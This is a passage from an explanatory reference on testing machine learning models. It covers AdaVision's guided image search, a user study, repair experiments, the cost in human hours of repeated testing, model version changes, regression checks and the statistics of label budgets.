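The weight of the pictures is

$$w_i = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin \alpha}$$

and the weight of the words is

$$w_t = \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin \alpha}$$

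Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. As $\lambda$ increases from 0 to 1, the query moves from the pictures toward the words.

If the angle is 60 degrees and $\lambda$ is 0.5, both weights are $\sin 30° / \sin 60° = 0.5 / 0.866 = 0.577$, and the query lies 30 degrees from each vector. If both vectors have length 1, a plain average would point in the same direction but have a length of 0.866. Spherical interpolation keeps the length at 1 and changes the angle in proportion to $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the weights are 0.816 for the pictures and 0.299 for the words, and the query lies 15 degrees from the pictures and 45 from the words.

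The words "stop sign" alone would mostly return ordinary stop signs, which a good detector handles, so the query also includes pictures of missed signs. Using only those pictures could lead the search to snowy streets in general. The software samples new pictures, weights and $\lambda$ for each query, so it searches several areas around the known failures.

The search is hill climbing, as in AdaTest, but it can only return pictures that are already online. This limit matters less than it did in the 2016 experiments by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which used a pool of cat and dog pictures, because billions are available online.

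### Sorting the results to save labels

For each group, the software trains two small support vector classifiers on the tester's marks and retrains them after every round. These are simple models that draw a boundary between two classes, and training them takes less than a second.

The pass/fail classifier takes as input the CLIP embedding of the picture joined to the CLIP embedding of the target model's output. It needs both because a photo of bananas on a kitchen counter is a pass if the target model answers "banana" and a failure if it answers "microwave". The relevance classifier predicts which pictures are off-topic. The software puts these last and sorts the others by how far they lie on the failing side of the pass/fail boundary. It also displays the predicted result, so the tester can skip predicted passes once the predictions seem accurate enough.

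Skipping saves time but leaves part of the judging to the classifier. If the classifier wrongly predicts a failure, the tester sees the picture near the top of the list and corrects the verdict. If it wrongly predicts a pass, the picture goes lower in the list and the tester may never look at it. These missed failures do little harm when the aim is to collect enough failures to recognise a group, but they are a bigger problem for anyone estimating a failure rate by counting the predicted verdicts.

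### Suggesting new groups

Gao and colleagues thought marking pictures was easy but thinking of new groups was hard, even for a tester who only has to examine stop signs. AdaVision therefore gets ideas from GPT-3. It puts the object's name into ready-made requests such as "List some unexpected places to see a {LABEL}". Other requests are for unusual varieties, artistic representations, objects of the same shape, and conditions that make the object hard to see.

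The software then combines the answers with groups the tester has already explored, puts those with the highest failure rates last, and has GPT-3 continue the list. After a tester has found failures on snowy signs, the new suggestions should therefore tend towards similar problems. The tester chooses which groups are worth exploring. In the user study, 24 of the 34 participants who used the suggestions found them helpful for exploration.

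### Does steering by failures help?

Gao and colleagues first tested the mixed queries on their own, using 12 deliberately broad groups. Six had the form "a photo of a banana", and the other five objects were a broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. The remaining six groups were road scenes with a cyclist, motorcycle, car, stop sign, person or animal. For each group, one of the researchers labelled the first 100 pictures from AdaVision's search and the first 100 from a search that used only the words.

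The target models rarely failed on such ordinary descriptions, so at first neither search found much. Once AdaVision's search had a few failures to work from, it quickly found more and clearly outperformed the other search. The result also suggests that the method will struggle when a model makes almost no mistakes on a broad group, because the search then has few failures to guide it and the tester has to supply a more specific description first.

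The user study had 40 participants from universities and companies, all of whom had taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Each did one round with the full tool and one with a reduced version, on different categories and in random order. The reduced version still searched LAION-5B by description and showed the target model's output, but it lacked mixed queries, classifiers and suggested groups.

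| | Classification | Object detection | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | ViT-H/14, a large image classifier | Google's Cloud Vision | OFA-Huge, a captioning model from Alibaba |
| Categories | Bananas, brooms | Bicycles, stop signs | Scenes in a kitchen or an elementary school |
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Minutes per round | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Failures needed for a group to count as an error | 10 | 8 | 10 |
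| Effect size, $d$ | 0.588 | 0.882 | 0.967 |

The researchers defined failure strictly. The classifier failed only if it named an object that was not in the picture, so "plate" was an acceptable answer for a banana on a plate. The detector failed only if it missed every bicycle or stop sign in the picture. Participants who tested the captioning model had to imagine visually impaired customers and ignore mistakes about number, colour, age and gender. They also had to move to another group after finding eight or ten failures, so that they could not increase their totals by staying in one bad group.

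On average, participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. The effect size in the table is the average gain per participant divided by the standard deviation of those gains. By the usual conventions, the effect was moderate for classification and large for the other two tasks. If the gains followed a bell curve, about 72% of classification participants and 83% of captioning participants would have done better with the full tool.

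The difference in distinct errors was larger. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 participants filled at least one group with the required eight or ten failures, and 12 filled two or more. With the reduced version, 16 filled at least one group, and only one participant filled two. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for the difficulty of finding errors was 3.05 with the full tool and 4.10 with the reduced one. Participants could see which version offered more help, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the counts.

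Still, 12 people used the full tool for 15 or 20 minutes without finding an error that met the threshold, even though they had technical training, a practice round and a given category to start from. The study also does not separate the effects of the mixed queries, classifiers and suggestions, because the reduced version lacked all three. The test with 12 groups suggests that the mixed queries account for some of the gain, but the classifiers and suggestions could also account for much of it.

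Besides the snowy signs, participants found that ViT-H/14 tended to predict "microwave" for images containing a kitchen counter and "cauldron" for images containing a witch's hat. The captioning model misdescribed oven mitts and musical instruments held near the mouth. In the exit survey, 84.6% of participants said they could not have found these errors with the analysis tools they already had.

Testing on new pictures is the only way to tell whether such groups are systematic errors. Gao and colleagues took the five groups with the most failures from one 20-minute session for each of six categories. One of the researchers ran two of these sessions. ViT-H/14 was right on 72.6% of new pictures from the 30 groups, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs for this task. The true gap is probably wider, because ImageNet's scoring marks some answers wrong when they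 name another object in the picture. The 30 groups had failure rates two to three times those of groups from Domino, a method that clusters errors automatically. An older classifier also had trouble with many of the 30.

A failure rate cannot show whether a failing group matters, and AdaVision leaves that judgment to the tester. The 30 groups include toy bananas, lemon clipart, flip-flops made into a door wreath and a sandal ornament hanging in a tree. A company that sorts photos for an online shop might care about the door wreath, but most developers probably would not.

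### Repairing the classifier

Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 further on 20 pictures from each of the 30 groups, 600 in total. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 pictures found with plain descriptions such as "an image of a banana". The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over three training runs for each repaired copy.

| Test pictures | Before | After training on plain pictures | After training on AdaVision's pictures |
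|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the 30 groups | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| The same groups, from Google's image search | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 19 control groups | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all categories | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| The six categories in five other datasets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |

The repair raised the model's performance on the failing groups above its ImageNet average, without lowering that average. It also worked on pictures from Google's image search, so the model had not merely adapted to peculiarities of LAION-5B.

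The control groups test for the kind of mistake that RoBERTa made after its first repair, when it began to label nearly everything about immigration neutral. ViT-H/14 had often mistaken tea with lemon for consommé. If the repair had taught it to answer "lemon" for any bowl or cup of brown liquid, it would fail on consommé. So Gao and colleagues included consommé among the controls, along with microwaves in kitchens, witches with cauldrons and people holding mops. Accuracy on the controls did not fall.

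The plain pictures, which were collected without searching for failures, raised accuracy on the failing groups by 9.9 percentage points, more than half of the 18.6 points gained with AdaVision's pictures. Much of the model's trouble was probably with web pictures of these objects in general, and a developer could have fixed that part with far less work. The guided search helped with the rest, as AdaVision's pictures raised accuracy by 8.7 points more than the plain ones did.

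Gao and colleagues also tested 12 failing groups that they had left out of the training, such as bananas in fruit salad and lemons on waffles. Accuracy on these groups rose from 61.0% to 74.7%, compared with 65.6% after training on plain pictures. The repair therefore fixed some errors that were not in the training data, but the repaired model still failed on about a quarter of these pictures.

The detector's failures on snowy stop signs were not fixed. When a tester marks a classifier's output for a picture of a banana as a failure, the correct answer is already known to be "banana". A detector needs to be trained on where the sign is in the picture, and a captioning model needs a correct caption, but a "fail" mark contains neither. Someone would have to add this information to every failed picture, or the developer would have to use a training method that learns from wrong answers alone.

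### Where the method reaches its limits

Retrieval works best for everyday scenes. Gao and colleagues expect it to work less well on medical or satellite images, which LAION-5B may not cover well and which CLIP probably represents poorly. CLIP also has trouble with complicated descriptions, particularly those that contain several relations whose order matters. A search for "a cyclist behind a car in front of a bus" may return pictures of a cyclist, a car and a bus in any arrangement. The tester then spends more time marking pictures off-topic, and may find it nearly impossible to retrieve some groups that are easy to describe.

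The repair experiment covered six categories and a single round. The control groups are a good check, but people chose them by thinking of likely side effects, and nobody searched the repaired model for new errors. In AdaTest's experiments, such a search found the misjudged statements about deportations. Gao and colleagues also warn that models smaller than ViT-H/14 may forget more when trained on the failures, so their developers may have to mix in original training data.

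These results all concern models available in 2022. Google can change its service at any time, so the snowy stop signs are evidence of what such errors look like and how people find them, but not of what Cloud Vision does today.

### The picture collection is no longer available in the same form

When Gao and colleagues ran AdaVision, it depended on the public index of LAION-5B. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023) announced the same day that it was taking its datasets down. In January 2024, a user reported on the GitHub page for the search software AdaVision relied on that the LAION-5B service was down, and asked for indices of other collections.

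LAION released a cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), it contains about 5.5 billion links, and LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups, along with far more entries that its filters flagged. Researchers have to state their affiliation to get access. LAION also strongly advises against industrial use, which alone would rule the list out for many companies that need to test products.

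The cleaned list also appears to lack the CLIP embeddings that AdaVision used for searching. The English portion that LAION offers for download takes up 467 gigabytes for about 2.1 billion entries, or roughly 220 bytes per entry. That is enough for a link and a caption but far too little for an embedding. Anyone who wants to search the pictures this way would first have to download them and recompute the embeddings.

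Fondant, a data-processing project, did this for a much smaller collection after the LAION-5B index disappeared. It downloaded 72% of the pictures, about 9.25 million, and computed their embeddings in a little over eight hours on four graphics processors. At that speed, 5.5 billion pictures would take the same four processors almost seven months, even with Fondant's version of CLIP, which was smaller than AdaVision's. A large part of the original collection is also no longer online, so *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had to check that each of the 10,000 pictures it used from the cleaned list was still available.

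Smaller collections are easier to search. ClickHouse, a database company, describes how to build a local index of 100 million entries from LAION-5B with the same version of CLIP that AdaVision used. Building the index can take a few hours. But a smaller collection contains fewer examples, which matters most for the rare groups that a tester hopes to find. If one picture in ten million shows a stop sign partly covered by snow, the original collection would contain about 585 such pictures, the ClickHouse subset about ten, and Fondant's collection one.

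Gao and colleagues note that AdaVision could use any large collection of unlabelled pictures, or an image generator, instead of LAION-5B. A company that tests a detector for cars could index its own camera footage, which would be closer to the images the detector will process on the road. The company would first need enough footage of snow to test the detector in those conditions.

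## How much human time repeated testing takes

AdaTest and AdaVision both need a person in every round of the search. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) objected to AdaVision because having a person in the loop makes systematic errors more expensive to find. They argued that a procedure without one can be preferable for anyone who audits models regularly or has many to audit. They were presenting such a procedure, PromptAttack, which tests image classifiers on generated images.

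Most of these researchers work for Bosch and had uses such as automated driving in mind, where a classifier must not fail badly on any group that could occur, however rare. Checking for this is a much bigger job than the one AdaVision's participants had. Someone who finds two failing groups in 20 minutes has learned something useful about the model, but has not checked the hundreds of other groups on which it might fail.

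### A budget in hours

A company can estimate its yearly cost by multiplying a few numbers:

$$H = M \times V \times C \times h \times (1 - r)$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $V$ the number of versions of each model per year, and $C$ the number of categories that testers search in each version. A session for one category takes $h$ hours, and $r$ is the share of the work that testers save by reusing earlier tests.

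AdaVision's sessions for image classifiers lasted 20 minutes. At one session per category, testing a classifier with 1,000 categories, the number in the usual version of ImageNet, would take about 333 hours. Testing twelve versions of the classifier a year would take 4,000 hours, or 1,200 if reuse saved 70% of the work. At 1,800 working hours a year, that saving would reduce the need from a little over two full-time testers to two-thirds of one.

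This is an illustration and not a measurement. Gao and colleagues used 20-minute sessions on a handful of categories, and the 12 versions and the 70% are simply assumptions. Changing them changes the result a lot:

| One model, 12 versions a year, unless stated otherwise | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 categories, no reuse | 4,000 |
| 1,000 categories, 70% reuse | 1,200 |
| The same, but with nothing to reuse for the first version | 1,433 |
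| 1,000 categories, 40% reuse | 2,400 |
| 1,000 categories, 70% reuse, two testers per category | 2,400 |
| 1,000 categories, 70% reuse, five models | 6,000 |
| 20 categories, no reuse | 80 |

The number of categories probably matters most, because it varies widely between products. A company whose detector has to find only 20 kinds of road sign could search all of them every month, without reusing anything, in about two weeks of work a year. Raising the reuse share also has a large effect once the share is high. An increase from 70% to 85% would halve the hours, because the share of the work left to testers would fall from 30% to 15%.

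The length of a testing session is hard to estimate. Gao and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour, including a five-minute video, instructions, ten minutes of practice, two rounds of testing and a survey. A regular tester would need the introduction only once. But 20 minutes of searching yields groups of pictures on which the model seems to fail, and someone still has to measure the failure rates on new pictures. Gao and colleagues judged 50 new pictures for each of five groups per category. At five seconds per picture, 250 pictures take about 21 minutes, so this step would roughly double the time per category. Auditors who have to report failure rates would need this step, but developers who just want pictures for retraining could skip it.

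Repairing a model also adds versions to test. Ribeiro and Lundberg needed three or four rounds of testing for each group they repaired, so a team that repairs its model before each release will test more versions than it releases. The team can limit the extra rounds to the repaired groups and anything the repair might have damaged.

### How often models change

Twelve versions a year is plausible for a team that retrains its own model every month. A team that pays for access to someone else's model does not control how often that model changes.

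The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what language models can do. In 2026, it published how long each top model had led the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. A customer who always switched to the top model would have had a new one to test about seven times a year.

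Few customers follow a ranking that closely, and some of the changes were too small to justify a switch, because Epoch AI counted every increase in the estimated score, even if it was within the margin of error. But customers who stay with one company also get new models often. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, followed by versions 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and, in April 2026, 5.5, or about one every nine weeks. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus, from 4.1 to 4.8, between August 2025 and May 2026. Either pace comes to five or six versions a year, and testing that many would take half the hours in the example.

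Customers cannot always avoid a change by staying with the old version. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The first test, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI still offered under the same dated version name. Facchini sent it the same prompts and got a significantly different pattern of bias. Its bias toward founders from elite universities, for example, had shrunk by about a fifth.

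It is not certain that OpenAI changed the model. Facchini's 2025 records lack the model name that the server reported, and the experiment cannot show what caused the difference. The retirements and replacements are better documented. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of them, and in October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began answering requests for it with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

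The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. In all 16 runs, across providers and dates, the models gave more money to founders from elite universities. A tester who had found this bias in 2025 would still have known what to look for in 2026, but would have had to measure its size again.

Larger shifts can happen within two months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used a model name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. Smaller differences may be noise. The same paper mentions an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

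Software can watch for such changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Fireworks had the highest rate of any provider, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year.

Their software sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the software averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. It then repeatedly shuffles the requests between the two periods to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. In experiments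 with small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

With such an alarm, a team could retest only after something had changed, instead of every month. But new hardware can set off the alarm as well as a new model can, and the alarm doesn't show which groups the change affected. Many endpoints also don't return the probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them.

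A product can change even when its model is fixed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that developers edit their prompts and update the documents that a model draws on. In a regulated product, a large enough shift in behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards of safety and performance. These gates would spare people from examining obviously bad updates, but they only work while the old version is still available.

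Some laws allow much longer gaps between tests. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit is valid for up to a year. An employer whose tool switches to each new model its provider releases could use five models before needing another audit.

### Costs that the hours leave out

The budget does not account for differences between testers. The detector of offensive content failed almost twice as often on one Microsoft annotator's tests as on a colleague's. If the first annotator had tested the model in January and the second in February, the company would have concluded that the failure rate had nearly halved, even though the model had not changed. Repeated testing therefore needs either the same testers each time or a fixed set of tests. However, testers leave, and a fixed set cannot reveal new kinds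 of error.

With the full version of AdaVision, 70% of participants found at least one error. If every session had an independent 70% chance of success, adding a second tester would raise the chance of finding an error in a category to 91%, but would double the human time. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because some categories are hard for everyone. However, a second person may find different errors, since AdaTest++ users mostly searched different areas.

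The tester's background also matters for some errors. Testers in AdaTest's political study represented the opposite side poorly, so Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that it may be important to find testers from every group a model could harm. Because finding experts in all of these groups is often impractical, they suggest giving a tool like AdaTest to non-experts. That makes recruitment easier, but each additional group still needs its own sessions, and someone has to find the testers and keep them available for the next version.

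Testers also get tired. AdaVision's participants worked for an hour, whereas one person would need more than eight weeks of full-time work to go through 1,000 categories once. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Marking pictures is more varied than watching a pointer, so the decline may be smaller, but a time estimate that assumes eight equally productive hours a day is probably too low.

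People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Failures should become rarer as developers repair a model, so people who test it repeatedly may miss a larger share of those that remain. AdaVision's sorting may reduce this problem, but only while it still has enough failures to learn from.

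Finally, people who test for harmful outputs have to read them. In 2023, *Time* magazine interviewed four workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter, and all four said the work had mentally scarred them. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reported that people they paid to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models generally enjoyed the work and felt they were helping to make AI safer. These testers chose their own subjects, whereas the workers in Kenya had to read what they were given. Regular retesting could resemble the work in Kenya, because somebody has to go through the same unpleasant groups of outputs for every version of a model. An employer can offer support and limit each person's hours, but shorter hours mean that more testers are needed for the same amount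 of work.

### When another round is cheap

A year before Metzen and colleagues raised their objection, Ribeiro and Lundberg called further testing with AdaTest "low-cost", partly because testers can start from the tests of an earlier session, even one on a different model.

A short testing session can reveal many errors. A bilingual speaker with no technical background tested two commercial products for 20 minutes each, dividing the time between AdaTest and a tool similar to Dynabench. In a translation system, the tester found 32 words with the wrong gender using AdaTest and 4 using the other tool. In a system that identifies people's names in text, the tester found 16 errors with AdaTest and none with the other tool. Separately, one team used AdaTest on a model that matched texts to videos, which outside reviewers had already attacked several times. A single short session still revealed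 new errors, including gender bias, and the team then planned collections of tests for all of its models.

These were all first sessions with the tool, however, so they show only that an hour of guided search is worthwhile on a product that nobody has tested this way before. Dynabench's crowd workers succeeded less often against stronger models, which suggests that the same hour would yield less on the tenth version, after testers had found the easy errors and developers had fixed them.

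The two sides also compare AdaTest and AdaVision with different alternatives. Ribeiro and Lundberg compare AdaTest with other methods that depend on people, such as CheckList, whose templates are laborious, and Dynabench, whose rounds can take months. An hour with AdaTest is short by that standard. Metzen and colleagues compare guided search with a program that searches without human help and can run again overnight on the next model.

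For a single product, Ribeiro and Lundberg seem to be right. The team that built a task detector spent about four hours on testing and repairs with AdaTest. Repeating this for 12 versions a year would take about 48 hours, which is little compared with the rest of the work on a model. This assumes that the team wants to find and fix some important errors, and that it already has people who know the product.

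Metzen and colleagues are right about audits that have to cover many groups or many models. A company with 100 such models would need 4,800 hours a year even at four hours per version. Their objection is also stronger when testing has to rule out serious missed errors, because short sessions that follow one person's ideas cannot do that.

Reusing a large share of tests would narrow the gap between them. With 95% reuse, testing 1,000 categories across 12 versions, as in the example, would take only 200 hours a year. But old tests mainly reveal whether old errors remain, so some of the time saved would come from not looking for new ones.

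## Reusing earlier tests and asking people for fewer labels

Once a team has searched a model for errors, it can run the same tests on the next version before starting a new search. It can also have people judge a small, well-chosen sample of outputs and use statistics to estimate how they would judge the rest. In both cases, people still decide what counts as a failure. These methods mostly save time on measuring errors the team already knows about, and they help less with finding new ones.

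### Running old tests on another model

Ribeiro and Lundberg intended AdaTest's tree of groups to remain useful beyond the model it was built on. To test this, they took a small tree from their search of Microsoft's sentiment classifier and ran it on Google's. Google's classifier immediately failed tests in every group except the one on immigration, where it passed them all. After one round of suggestions, they found failures in that group too, such as "I am an immigrant myself", which the classifier labelled negative, and further rounds produced more.

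They added these failures to the group of tests and ran the group on Amazon's classifier, which also passed every test. One round of suggestions again found related failures, including "I am a DREAMer" (a name for immigrants who came to the United States as children without legal status).

Anyone who had only rerun the stored immigration tests would have passed both Google's and Amazon's classifiers, even though both had a version of the error. The old tests were still useful as examples for the generator, and a person needed only one more round to find the new failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg don't report how many tests failed or how long the work took, so a company can't use their demonstration to estimate what share of its testing hours it would save.

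They also reused part of the tree to test translation, by having Google's and Microsoft's services translate its sentences into another language and back. "The icing on this cake is delicious" came back from Portuguese with the cherry praised instead of the icing, and "wontons" in another sentence came back from Chinese as "ghosts". They could reuse the sentences but not the expected answers, because "should not be negative" doesn't help judge a translation.

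Even when the task stays the same, the human time needed for a rerun depends on the type of output. Software can check a sentiment label against a stored expectation without human help. If the model writes captions or other free text, someone has to judge its new output, even when the input is reused from an earlier test.

AdaVision's developers measured how well groups of pictures that reveal errors in one model also reveal errors in another. They took the 30 groups that testers had found on ViT-H/14 and tried them on ResNet-50, an older and weaker image classifier, without searching again. The failure rates below are for the same six object categories.

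| Pictures | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Found with plain descriptions, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| From ImageNet | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| New pictures from the 30 groups | 28.47% | 56.93% |

Both models failed about two and a half times as often on the 30 groups as on ImageNet, so the groups that testers found using one model were also difficult for others. But these two models were weaker than the original, and reusing tests on a weaker model is easy because it is likely to fail wherever a stronger one does. Developers usually need to reuse tests from an old version on a better one, which is harder.

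Earlier tests also become less useful once a model has trained on them, as happens in AdaTest's and AdaVision's repairs. This can happen without the tester knowing. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, give leaks of test data into training as one reason evaluators have to keep collecting new data. A group stays useful for longer than its tests, because a tester can use a description such as "bananas on a kitchen counter" to fetch new pictures after the model has trained on the old ones. People still have to judge the new pictures, but they don't have to discover the group again.

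### Checking what an update broke

Software developers rerun old tests after every change to make sure that whatever used to work still does. They call this regression testing. An update to a machine learning model can raise average accuracy and still cause many "negative flips", which are inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, say that negative flips in classifiers are most likely when developers add new categories. The extra categories leave less room between the old ones, so a small shift in a boundary can make a previously correct answer wrong.

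Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. They studied five ordinary updates, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and one much larger jump. The ordinary updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on a programming test set, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 tasks that its predecessor had solved. One of these tasks was to write a program that counts the collisions when $n$ cars drive in each direction and every car meets every oncoming car. Qwen2.5 gave the correct formula, $n^2$, but Qwen3 gave $n(n-1)/2$.

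Sheng and Lu checked whether low confidence in the old model's correct answers could help a team choose which tests to rerun. They compared pairs of one negative flip and one answer that stayed right, and measured how often the old model had been less confident about the flip. Guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions from a broad knowledge test, the figure was 74–84% for the five ordinary updates, so low confidence was a useful warning. On the programming tasks, it was 44–64%, hardly better than guessing.

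They also tried the new model's confidence and several measures of how much the update changed the model's probabilities. No measure was best for every task and update. Most also require access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial services don't have. It therefore seems safest to keep all the old tests and rerun them wherever software can check the answers.

The testing software can also cause apparent regressions. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos. One video in each pair shows something physically impossible, such as an object passing through a barrier, and the model must rate the other as more plausible. They ran each pair with four settings for how much of the video the model sees, and counted how many of the four answers were right.

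During the study, they found that their software was averaging meaningless zeros into the scores. Fixing this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 pairs changed category, and eight went from right in all four settings to wrong in all four, or the reverse. In a second revision, they changed how the software handled the start of each video. Accuracy rose to 51.1%, while 114 pairs got worse and 100 got better.

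The number of pairs with a mostly correct result fell in the second revision, from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because more pairs ended in a two-two tie, which the calculation leaves out. V-JEPA 2 does no better than guessing on this test, so its answers may flip more easily than those of a good model, but the model was identical throughout. A team that compares test results over time needs to record the versions of both its testing software and the model, and to compare results test by test.

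### How many labels a guarantee requires

Old tests don't show whether a new version is better overall. To find out, a team needs a random sample of inputs with correct labels, and the sample can be surprisingly large. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that calculates how large the sample must be and automatically checks each new version against conditions the team has written, such as "at least one point more accurate than the old version".

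The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is $a$ and that its measured accuracy on $n$ random inputs is $\hat{a}$. The probability that the measurement is too high by $\epsilon$ or more is limited by

$$P(\hat{a} - a \geq \epsilon) \leq e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

If the team accepts a probability $\delta$ of such an error, it can set the right side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $n$:

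$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For an error of one percentage point ($\epsilon = 0.01$) and 99.99% confidence ($\delta = 0.0001$), the formula gives $9.21 / 0.0002$, or about 46,000 labels. This covers errors in one direction only. Covering both requires replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/2$, which raises the number to about 49,500.

If the team tests 32 models on the same inputs, it has 32 chances of getting a misleading result. To keep the total risk at $\delta$, it can allow each model a risk of $\delta/32$. The number of labels needed depends on the risk only through its logarithm, so the other 31 models add just 17,000 labels.

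This works if the developers have fixed all 32 models in advance, or at least never see the results. If they learn after each test whether the model passed, they can use that to choose the next model, and may gradually fit their models to the test set without seeing it. The 32 results can form $2^{32}$ possible sequences of passes and fails, each of which could lead to a different model. The guarantee has to hold for all of them, so each can be allowed a risk of only $\delta/2^{32}$.

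| What the team tests | Risk allowed for each | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | $\delta$ | 46,052 |
| 32 models fixed in advance | $\delta/32$ | 63,381 |
| 32 models, each depending on earlier results | $\delta/2^{32}$ | 156,956 |

The last number is large, but it is still smaller than the two million or so labels needed to use a new test set for each of the 32 models. The tolerance matters most, since accepting an error of five points instead of one would reduce all three numbers by a factor of 25.

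Comparing two versions takes even more labels. Both measured accuracies can be off, so each is allowed only half the tolerance, which quadruples the number of labels. For 32 comparisons, developers need about 267,000 labels if they get no feedback and 642,000 if they do.

### How ease.ml/ci reduces the number

The system's main saving comes from the fact that successive versions usually give the same answer. When they do, the label makes no difference to the comparison, because both versions are right or both are wrong. Software can count how often they disagree without any labels. If they disagree on at most a share $p$ of inputs, the difference in accuracy varies much less from sample to sample than Hoeffding's inequality has to assume. Renggli and colleagues therefore use a different one, Bennett's inequality, which takes this into account:

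$$n = \frac{\ln(4H/\delta)}{p\,h(\epsilon/p)}, \qquad h(u) = (1+u)\ln(1+u) - u$$

Here $H$ is the number of models. With $p = 0.1$, 32 comparisons require about 29,000 labels without feedback and 67,000 with feedback, about a tenth of the earlier numbers.

People also only need to label the inputs on which the two versions disagree. For a single comparison, the formula gives about 21,900 inputs, and people label a tenth of them, or 2,188, which takes about three hours at five seconds per label. Renggli and colleagues present this as the daily work for a team that submits one version a day, but they leave out the allowance for 32 models. Including it would raise the number of labels per version to about 2,900 without feedback and 6,800 with feedback, minus any inputs already labelled for an earlier version.

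A team can also avoid the many extra labels that feedback requires by replacing the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, developers have seen only failures, so only one sequence of results is possible at each step. This suits teams that expect few models to pass, such as those that require an improvement of ten points. The system alerts the team when a test set has reached its limit, and developers can then use the old set to improve their models.

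Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models from a competition on recognising emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 labels for a tolerance of two points and 99.8% confidence. Because successive models disagreed on at most 10% of inputs, the 5,509 labels the organisers published were enough.

The time estimates are optimistic for many tasks. Five seconds may be enough to recognise a stop sign, but if each label took a minute, 2,188 labels would take more than 36 hours. The system also assumes that the inputs stay the same over time and cannot detect when users start sending different ones.

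More importantly, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. In the example at the start of this reference, snowy stop signs raised the overall failure rate from 5% to 5.08%. A test with a tolerance of one point could not detect this, even with 157,000 labels. Once someone has found the group, a team can measure it separately, but each group needs its own labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one group's failure rate to within five points with 95% confidence takes 738 labels, or about 22,000 for 30 groups. With the 50 pictures per group that AdaVision's developers judged, the inequality guarantees any single group's failure rate only to within 19 points.

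### Choosing which inputs people label

Random samples waste labels on inputs that the model almost certainly gets right. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method in which software chooses more of the inputs where it predicts errors, then corrects its estimate of the model's error for this uneven sampling.

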